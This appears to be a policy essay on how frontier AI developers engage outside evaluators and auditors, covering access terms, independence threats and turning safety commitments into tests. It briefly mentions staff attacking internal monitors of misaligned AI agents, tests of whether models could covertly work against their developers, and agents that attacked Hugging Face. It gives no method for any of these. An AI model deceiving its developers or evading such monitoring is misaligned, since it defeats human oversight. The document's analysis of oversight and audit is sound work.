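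SOC 2 and AIUC-1 produce evidence about different things. A SOC 2 report might establish that only authorised staff can change an agent's settings, but not whether a stranger could talk the agent into ignoring them. AIUC's tests could show that. If a company combined the two, an accounting firm would examine the controls against the AICPA's criteria, and AIUC would test the agent's behaviour against its own. The accounting firm would sign the SOC 2 report and AIUC would issue any AIUC-1 certificate, so a customer would need to know which organisation was responsible for each finding.

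The SOC 2 criteria may soon change too. The AICPA has proposed updates and is accepting comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

These schemes cover AI agents that businesses use or sell, not a frontier developer's safety framework. A customer-service agent built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic could pass every AIUC-1 test, but its certificate would not show whether the model's developer had tested the model for help with biological weapons or protected its weights from theft. The AIUC-1 tests are also much easier to repeat across clients. AIUC can reuse many scenarios from one agent to the next, whereas few organisations can safely run even one good test of biological risk.

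### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers by how much they can see and who controls what they publish. The news site Infobae describes the system in its report on Anthropic's announcement of 15 October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR was the only organisation in it when Anthropic announced the system.

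Limited access had been a common complaint. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators often got too little time, information and use of the model, which could make their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so they proposed a taxonomy of access. Anthropic's tiers address the same problem for one company.

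In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it gives METR access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, but cannot share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. The six work under enforceable agreements, and METR keeps the rest of its staff out of the work, which is useful because METR also evaluates OpenAI.

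Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's working conditions resemble those of the examiners more than its authority does, because Anthropic invited METR and a bank cannot choose its regulator.

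The publication terms came out of a negotiation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. An organisation doing its first review for Anthropic would therefore have the least freedom to publish bad news. An audit firm new to the field would presumably start under these terms, and would have trouble assuring outsiders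 if its client could withhold the report.

### What METR has examined at Anthropic

METR had been examining Anthropic's work for about a year before its staff began working on site. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications. In these reports, Anthropic presents its case, threat by threat, for how much risk its models pose. METR reviewed the August 2026 report in parts, publishing a review of the misalignment section in October and one of the section on automated research and development in November. It has also tested Anthropic's controls directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026.

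METR therefore tests systems, reads documents, and publishes the result itself. Its timetable mostly follows Anthropic's, because it reviews each report after the company has written it. The documents can also change during the review. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section of the February report, because Anthropic planned to amend the text. METR promised a further update if the final changes materially affected its opinions.

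METR chooses how to assess the argument, but Anthropic sets some of the criteria, namely the capability thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of these thresholds since the previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An adequacy review assesses the level of risk, while whether a model has crossed a threshold matters for compliance. METR could therefore accept Anthropic's overall conclusion and still doubt that the models were below the company's own threshold. A compliance reviewer would also have had to ask what Anthropic was required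 to do if the models had crossed it, and whether Anthropic had done so. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned, a long time in AI development.

METR published a second document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions,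 and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check but thought they were right.

These redactions are a poor guide to the embedded team's work because the terms were different. McCandlish wrote that the assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic could remove any information from the assessment that was not already public, but with the embedded team it can remove only information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR's review of the section on automated research also belonged to the earlier project, so neither document shows how the new terms work in practice.

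METR's terms also vary with the job. In September, it evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but did not assess the model's alignment. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR did this work unpaid, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Readers who see METR's name on a report about Anthropic therefore need to check which agreement METR worked under.

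### Accenture and Faculty

Accenture's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to a compliance review, at least in its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that embedded evaluators can assess how a company operates and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". The tasks it lists are more technical: evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

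Faculty, the specialist AI company that Accenture bought, leads the work. Accenture describes Faculty as experienced in testing models for leading AI developers, so one organisation can both test models and examine records. Buying Faculty gave Accenture knowledge of AI but not an audit practice. Accenture is a consulting firm, and Homewood and colleagues graded consulting firms low for experience with compliance reviews.

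Anthropic noted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. When it announced the agreement, the criteria for deciding whether it had kept a commitment were therefore still undecided, as were the form and frequency of Accenture's reports. In September Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but in October METR was the only organisation with that level of access, so Accenture's team either had not yet started or was working with less.

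Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as money for building evaluation capacity and Accenture, more broadly, as investment in AI safety, so the figure is not the price of a review. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The two companies also already run a joint business group, which a judgment of independence would have to take into account. METR, by contrast, uses its own funding. The Accenture agreement is not exclusive on either side, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

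### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI has also moved from remote testing towards work inside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to its claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Confirming that a safeguard works does not show whether the company had it in place before release.

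METR's evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how such an assessment worked. OpenAI provided the final model, a variant it called "railfree", and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about key claims. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. In October, METR reported on a more intrusive exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

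In November OpenAI announced agreements with four specialists. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's post and describes what each specialist will do.

| Specialist | What it examines | What it is meant to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, some of them unreleased, with training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
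| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | How well aligned the model is and how well the monitoring works, in two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations from post-training, the later stages of training | What those evaluations miss or could do better |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs | How to find and correct faults, including faults in alignment |

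Depending on the evaluation, the specialists can see saved versions of a model, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. The same organisation therefore both tests the model and examines the records for its subject, and OpenAI has not named a general assurance firm to examine the records.

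In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Transluce is confirming the developer's own work, while Apollo Research is closer to testing robustness. Goodfire's role looks more like supplementation, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish its findings, but its work is less suitable as assurance for outsiders than it is useful to OpenAI.

OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Some of the work fits the Accord well, because an outsider who asks whether safeguards would detect a deceptive model is checking whether a control operates as intended. But the four assignments mostly concern alignment and monitoring. As ITPro describes them, none covers the protection of model weights, safeguards against biological misuse, or whether the company would stop a release when its framework required it. OpenAI calls this the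 first phase, so later agreements may cover more.

None of the four is responsible for combining the findings into a conclusion on the whole framework. If Apollo Research found that a safeguard misses some deceptive behaviour, and METR found that monitoring of the training run is sound, readers would have to work out what the two results meant together. OpenAI expects to publish reports and set up longer embedded engagements, but ITPro gives no timetable.

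On publication, OpenAI told Reuters it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. It also thinks developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that assessors should control their findings. Agreeing on scope in advance is also normal in assurance work, but a company that helps set the scope can still influence the overall picture without editing the findings.

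### The other signatories

Less is known about whom the Accord's other signatories have engaged. Google and Meta took part in a METR pilot early in 2026, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Featured Research*, xAI has given METR access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. Neither arrangement counts as hiring an external auditor under the Accord. No choice by Nvidia is publicly known either, and all of them have until 31 December 2026 to make one.

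METR was unusually frank about how the pilot depended on good relations with the companies. It offered them a "silent exit option", avoided inviting comparisons between them, and set itself a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. An auditor would also leave out a point that was trivial or poorly supported, but should not let the client's goodwill affect that decision. A specialist that needs a company's permission for its next study will find this harder than an audit firm with thousands of other clients, even if the company pays the specialist nothing.

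### The promised compliance reviews

Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews, but no published review from either company is known, and it is unclear whether either commissioned one. METR's work at Anthropic does not settle this, because its reviews of the risk reports assess whether the company's argument about risk holds up and do not go through the promises in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, one by one. After METR's November assessment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would soon publish its own report, including where it stands against the policy. That would give an outside reviewer claims to check, but it would still be the company's account of itself.

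No Big Four firm is publicly known to have reviewed a frontier developer's safety framework with an AI specialist. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named a Big Four firm among their evaluators. A company could have privately commissioned a joint review for its board or lawyers, but customers and governments could not rely on a report they had never seen.

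## Checking independence before the work starts

The Accord sets no independence rules, so a board hiring reviewers needs to borrow a standard, and the accounting profession has the most detailed one. The board should apply it before signing a contract, because a reviewer who discovers a conflict halfway through has already seen the client's confidential information and started earning the fee.

### Five threats to a reviewer's judgement

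The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that many countries adopt or adapt. Under the code, a reviewer must be free of influences that would compromise professional judgement, and must appear free of them to a reasonable and informed outsider. The code names five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. An accountant who finds one must judge how serious it is, then remove its cause, reduce it to an acceptable level with a safeguard, or turn the work down.

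A self-interest threat exists when the reviewer stands to gain or lose from the result. For a general assurance firm, the fee for a safety review may be much smaller than what it could earn by installing the developer's products for other clients. An AI specialist may depend on a few developers for income or access. The prospect of being bought by the developer can also create this threat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might make another offer.

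Self-review means checking your own work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. An accounting firm could easily end up in this position if it had advised the developer on how to approve releases. A specialist could too. Goodfire is helping OpenAI correct faults during training, so it would be a poor choice to judge later whether those corrections worked.

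An advocacy threat arises when a reviewer promotes the client's position. An audit firm that has spent a year telling its customers that a model is safe for business use will find it awkward to report that the developer skipped its safety tests. A specialist that had publicly defended a developer's decision to release a model would face a similar problem when reviewing that decision.

Familiarity makes a reviewer too sympathetic. Accountants usually worry about this when an audit partner has dealt with the same finance director for years. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, work closely with the company by design. This probably helps them find problems, but it may also make it harder for them to accuse the people who helped them.

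Intimidation covers both actual and perceived pressure. A large client can threaten to take its business elsewhere, and a developer can cut off a specialist's access to its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to correct it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of its assessors' teams and can choose which staff they talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo Research's own announcement also states that OpenAI will select the staff. A developer that approves team members can exclude critics without threatening them.

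Hiring two firms does not remove these threats. Together they have both firms' conflicts of interest, and each can correct the other's leniency only in areas it understands. If the specialist is lenient with a developer when testing for biological risk, the audit firm may not notice.

### What accountants must ask an outside expert

The IESBA's code binds accountants, and most model evaluators are not accountants, so the IESBA put the duties on the accountant who uses the expert's work. Its new provisions, published in January 2025, take effect on 15 December 2026, as does ISAE 3000's ban on using an unsuitable expert's work.

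The provisions are more specific than ISAE 3000 about judging an outside expert's objectivity. In an assurance engagement, the accountant must ask the expert for written information about ties to the client, such as shares, loans, business relationships, other work for the client, and fees that depend on the outcome. The accountant then decides whether each tie threatens the expert's objectivity and whether a safeguard would reduce the threat enough. If no safeguard would, or if the accountant cannot tell, the accountant must not use the expert's work.

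Suppose a lead reviewer wants METR to test a developer's safeguards. METR could say that it takes no fee, but it would also have to disclose the free model use it receives and its earlier assessments of the same company. The lead reviewer might accept these ties if the developer guarantees METR's access until the report is finished. The lead reviewer would need to record its reasons, because METR's own claim of independence would not be enough.

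The rules for outside experts are looser than those for the signing firm. Members of the signing firm's team cannot hold any shares in the client. An outside expert with a small holding might still be acceptable if, for example, someone without shares repeated the most important tests. When a general firm employs the evaluators, they join its team and the stricter rules apply to them. The stricter rules would also apply to a specialist that signed its own report under ISAE 3000.

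The looser treatment makes sense for a property valuer who contributes one figure to a company's accounts. It is harder to defend in a review of a safety framework, where the specialist may produce most of the technical evidence and the accountant can only partly check it. A lead reviewer could reasonably hold the specialist to the stricter rules when reviewing the most important commitments.

### Reviewers that sell the developer's products

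Accenture's agreement to assess Anthropic is the clearest test of independence so far. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to sell Claude to large organisations. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude, Accenture would become a premier partner for Anthropic's coding product, and the companies would launch a joint offer to customers. Nine months later Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator.

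On the day of that second announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Its minimum terms, as quoted by AFP, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Tom's Guide compared the Accenture partnership with the second term, and it is hard to see how a dedicated business group could meet it. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Accenture breaks the other two.

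The IESBA's code leads to a similar answer. Its examples of a close business relationship include combining the firm's services with the client's products and marketing them together. A firm that gives assurance may have such a relationship only if any financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both sides. Accenture is not an accounting firm, so the code would apply only if it signed an assurance report under a standard that requires such rules. But the reasoning behind the rule still holds, because if Faculty's evaluators found that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment, their report could make Claude harder for their colleagues to sell.

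Anthropic chose Accenture anyway because it values the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and because few organisations could build evaluation teams at this scale. Accenture also plans to work for other developers, so it does not depend only on Anthropic. These are good reasons to use Accenture for technical tests that other people can repeat, but weaker reasons to rely on its opinion about whether Anthropic kept its commitments.

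Some of the Big Four have similar ties. PwC announced in May 2024 that it would become OpenAI's first reseller and its largest business customer. In October 2025, Deloitte announced an expanded alliance with Anthropic and plans to make Claude available to more than 470,000 of its people. Selling a developer's product is more of a problem than using it, because a reseller earns more when the developer does well. The IESBA's code generally accepts ordinary purchases on normal commercial terms. On these facts, PwC would be a poor choice to review OpenAI, and Deloitte would need to show that its alliance with Anthropic was insignificant to both sides.

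A developer could also turn to the firm that audits its accounts. According to the companies' annual reports for 2024, EY audited Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, while PwC audited Nvidia. An existing auditor already follows strict rules about what else it can sell the client and knows how the company runs its controls, but it also has a large recurring fee to lose. When the Securities and Exchange Commission tightened its auditor-independence rules in 2000, it was worried about the "increasingly complex web" of business and financial relationships around the large accounting firms and wanted an auditor "whose only master is the investing public". A safety review would add another paid service to those relationships, so the board's audit committee should know how much the firm earns from the company in total before approving the review.

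A few alliances and existing audits can quickly rule out all of the Big Four firms. A developer that wants a Big Four review later might therefore have to keep one of them free of sales agreements now.

### One company with several roles

AIUC has a different problem, because it runs nearly every part of its own certification scheme and also offers insurance. Each certificate brings in business, so AIUC gains if agents pass. When a certified agent goes wrong, AIUC also has to judge whether its own tests missed something, which is a self-review threat.

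Insurance could make AIUC stricter or more lenient, depending on who pays for the damage a certified agent causes. If AIUC had to pay, it would have a strong reason to fail a dangerous agent. If another insurer paid and AIUC earned a commission on each policy, AIUC would have more reason to certify as many agents as possible. A customer relying on the certificate should find out who would pay.

An accounting firm that criticised AIUC's tests would be criticising the organisation that accredits it. Many older certification schemes avoid this conflict by separating the roles. The International Organization for Standardization writes standards but does not certify companies, and national accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. AIUC could do something similar by letting a body that does not sell tests or insurance accredit and remove auditors.

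KPMG's position shows how roles can overlap. The firm is getting its own agent certified and joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. KPMG's announcement quotes an AIUC co-founder on "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG later becomes an AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC will be accrediting one of its customers, and KPMG will be auditing against a standard it helped shape. It would be one of many contributors, since the consortium now has more than 250 members. The announcement also describes AIUC's founders as experts from Anthropic. That background matters most when AIUC tests an agent built on Claude, and a developer or customer should then ask whether the people involved still have shares in Anthropic.

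### Who pays the specialists

METR relies mainly on donations. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

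METR does accept access and free tokens from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The free tokens are worth money, and METR describes the amount as significant. If a developer withdrew this support, METR could use its large donations to buy tokens for publicly sold models, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

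METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an undated post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding. By February 2026 it could no longer accept any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

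According to AFP, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of money, and the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This link is indirect, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen, such as its doubt about whether the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. But an accountant judging METR's objectivity would need to ask about the link, particularly if METR were comparing Anthropic with a rival.

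Some developers pay the specialists who evaluate them. In July 2025 survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had paid private consultants for some evaluations, but that payment did not depend on their findings. Such a term prevents a developer from withholding payment over unfavorable findings, but a consultant who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to report them.

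Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the difficulty "as always, is money", because evaluators need a viable business model. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that most evaluators are non-profits. Donations may cover a few studies a year, but if six developers each wanted a thorough annual review, donors would be paying for reviews that some of the world's richest companies could afford themselves.

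### Staff moves and shared beliefs

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of researchers. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. People who have built models know where to look for faults, so banning them from evaluation would waste useful knowledge. But they may have friends at their old employer, and some leave with shares in it. A less obvious problem is that an evaluator hoping for a job at a developer, where pay is far higher, may not want to offend the people who would hire them.

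The Trump administration's objection to AI safety reviewers concerns their beliefs more than money. Eastland reports in Bloomberg's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimated probabilities to decide how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development because they fear it could cause human extinction. Those ties nearly made outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump, and Sacks dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience". The administration still endorsed outside auditors in the Accord.

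The five threats in the IESBA's code mainly concern reviewers who are too kind to a client, so they fit this objection poorly. The AICPA's code, which American accountants follow, adds an "adverse interest" threat for reviewers whose interests are opposed to the client's. An evaluator who wanted a company to stop training its models might give too much weight to a marginal result. But an evaluator's views about AI risk are not evidence that a particular test was wrong, and people who study a danger professionally usually think it is serious. Excluding everyone who thinks so would rule out most specialists in AI risk, just as it would rule out most experts on biological weapons.

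Sacks's complaint about METR and Anthropic points to a different bias. Anthropic's chief executive has himself called for slower development, so an evaluator could in theory share a developer's outlook and treat that developer more leniently than its competitors. A joint review offers partial protection because the audit firm can insist that the evaluators fix their criteria before they see the results and apply the same criteria to each developer. The firm can also check that the report mentions tests whose results contradict the evaluators' conclusions. It probably cannot tell whether a borderline judgment about a model's abilities came from the data or from the evaluator's expectations, so another specialist with different views would need to review the most important of these judgments.

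### Comparing the remedies

A ban on other business with the developer is the easiest remedy for outsiders to check, since alliances between large companies are usually public. The open letter bans only "significant" business, a term that is open to dispute but avoids disqualifying a firm for buying a few subscriptions. A ban does not help when a specialist has no other business with the developer but still depends on it for access.

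Fee caps limit how much a reviewer depends on one client. Under the IESBA's code, if a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and have an outside accountant review its work. After five years, it ordinarily has to give up the audit. No frontier developer's safety review would bring a Big Four firm close to 15%. A specialist paid only by developers would find it almost impossible to stay below that threshold. If the six signatories to the Accord each paid it the same amount, each would account for 16.7% of its fees, and it would need a seventh equal client to get below 15%. A fee cap would also not count free tokens unless someone put a price on them.

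Rotation is meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with the company they review. The European Union generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, while American rules require a new lead partner after five. Changing firms would be difficult in AI evaluation, because a new team has to learn the developer's systems and there may be no replacement. Rotating individuals is more practical, particularly among embedded evaluators, who could change every year or two while their organisation kept its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Longer periods will leave fewer experienced people available.

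Pooled funding would break the direct link between a developer's payment and the reviewer it chose. Anthropic thinks money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. If developers paid into a fund under a fixed formula, none could punish a reviewer by withholding money, though they could still weaken the fund by leaving it together. Government money avoids that problem but exposes reviewers to political pressure. An administration that distrusts effective altruism, for example, might let that distrust influence whom it funds.

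Changing who pays may not help much if the developer still chooses the reviewer. The best evidence for changing both comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings repeated as a check. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show how much assignment alone contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than a judgment about a model's hidden abilities, and Gujarat had a large supply of auditors to assign.

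Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the only one companies could easily put in place before 31 December. Desai wants assessors to reveal relevant commercial relationships before they start and to document how they manage conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory and standardise terms of engagement, so that companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor. METR already opens some reports with a note on its terms. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and most readers cannot estimate how much it affected the result. Disclosure works better when someone, such as a lead reviewer or a board, can reject a firm because of what it disclosed.

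Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, so several potential reviewers helped write recommendations for regulating their own field. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in its standard, AEF-1. Such standards can stop developers from using competition between evaluators to get weaker conditions, as long as evaluators are willing to refuse work that does not meet the standard.

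### Whether strict rules would leave anyone qualified

Developers could reply that strict rules would disqualify nearly everyone who can do the work. Accenture's sales would disqualify it from reviewing Anthropic, and perhaps Deloitte's would too. METR would fail if free tokens counted as payment, and many people at every specialist organisation would fail if past employment counted. The Frontier Model Forum already finds few organisations capable of rigorous and secure assessments. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that oversight should not be in the hands of a few organisations, and very strict rules could have that effect.

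The shortage is mostly of specialists. Many accounting firms besides the Big Four can run an assurance engagement, and some have no sales agreement with a given developer. A board can therefore apply strict rules to the firm that signs the report without running out of candidates. It can be more flexible with the specialist, provided that the lead reviewer knows about each of the specialist's ties to the developer and has someone else repeat the tests most likely to be affected. The IESBA's code already makes a similar distinction.

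However few candidates there are, neither firm should be owned by the developer or paid according to its findings, because either arrangement makes the review worthless. These conditions exclude few organisations. A shortage of candidates is also a poor reason to let the developer block a report, because the developer can give up that power without finding another reviewer.

### A check before engaging a pair

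Directors who don't manage the product should run the independence check, and both firms should answer in writing. The company's finance and sales departments should supply their own list of dealings with each firm, since an audit partner may not know what colleagues in another country have sold to the company.

| What to establish | Reason to reject the firm | What may be enough otherwise |
|---|---|---|
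| Ownership | The developer owns or governs the firm, or is negotiating to buy it | A promise to report any future offer |
| Other business | The firm resells or jointly markets the developer's products on a significant scale | Disclosure, with sales staff kept away from the review |
| Past advice | The firm designed most of the controls under review | Another firm reviews the controls it designed |
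| Payment | Any fee or future contract depends on the findings | A fixed fee, with money set aside in advance |
| Dependence | The firm could not survive losing this client | Access and tokens guaranteed until the report is out |
| People | Team members who own the developer's shares refuse to sell them or step aside | Recent employees do not review their old team |
| Control | The developer can block the report or remove a reviewer for an unwelcome finding | Narrow redactions that the reviewer can disclose |
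| The other firm | One firm accredits the other or depends on it for most of its income | Each firm can report a disagreement directly to the board |

Suppose Anthropic's board considered Deloitte as lead reviewer and METR as the specialist. Deloitte's alliance with Anthropic would probably rule it out under "other business", so the board would look for an accounting firm that does not sell Claude. METR would pass the ownership and payment checks, but the board would still need to guarantee METR's access, and the accounting firm would have to ask about METR's donors and its staff's shareholdings. METR's embedded team might also be too close to the people under review, in which case METR could assign other employees to the tests. If the accounting firm signed a sales agreement with Anthropic during the review, the board would have to repeat the check before accepting the report.

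## Turning a written commitment into a test

Once a board has chosen its reviewers, the reviewers and the company have to agree on what to check. Safety frameworks rarely settle this, because most of their promises are broad. Homewood and colleagues use "operationalization" to mean turning such promises into points that someone can observe and score. A company could pass an easy test and fail a harder one on the same facts, so this step can decide the result before anyone looks at the evidence.

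### From a policy to a list of tests

The reviewer starts by listing every commitment, and can check the list against METR's nine common elements of safety frameworks, which range from capability thresholds to rules for updating the policy. For example, ten of the twelve frameworks METR examined included some form of accountability. If the list has nothing under that heading, the reviewer has missed a passage or the company has promised unusually little.

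The commitments may be spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports that describe its precautions. It promises to keep its practices in line with those descriptions or to report what changed, so a Risk Report can create duties that are not in the policy itself.

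Each entry also needs a date, because companies revise their policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version since 24 February. A review of the whole year would have to apply at least six versions, including the one carried over from 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework.

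The second step is to separate duties from aspirations. For example, Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its precautions, "not hard commitments". But it does promise to maintain the roadmap, publish it with redactions and report whether it met each goal. A reviewer should test the reporting, but not score Anthropic on whether it met the goals.

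Some duties apply only under certain conditions. Anthropic hopes to make outside review of its Risk Reports a regular practice, but it must obtain such a review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The reviewer has to establish whether both conditions were met before examining what the company did. If either was not, the result should be "not applicable", because a pass would give the company credit for meeting a requirement that did not apply.

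For each duty, the reviewer then states the objective, identifies the controls, writes the test, names the evidence and defines an exception. The objective is the outcome the company must achieve to keep its promise. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, describes an internal safety advisory group (SAG) that reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The objective is for the leaders to understand the remaining risk before they decide, and the control is SAG's review. To test it, the reviewer could compare the dates of SAG's advice and the leaders' decision for each release, using the two reports, SAG's minutes and the release approval as evidence. An exception would be a decision made before the advice arrived, or advice based on only one of the reports.

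The reviewer should define what counts as an exception before seeing any evidence. Otherwise, a friendly reviewer can usually find a reason to excuse a late meeting, and a hostile one can find fault with almost anything.

### Three ways to grade a commitment

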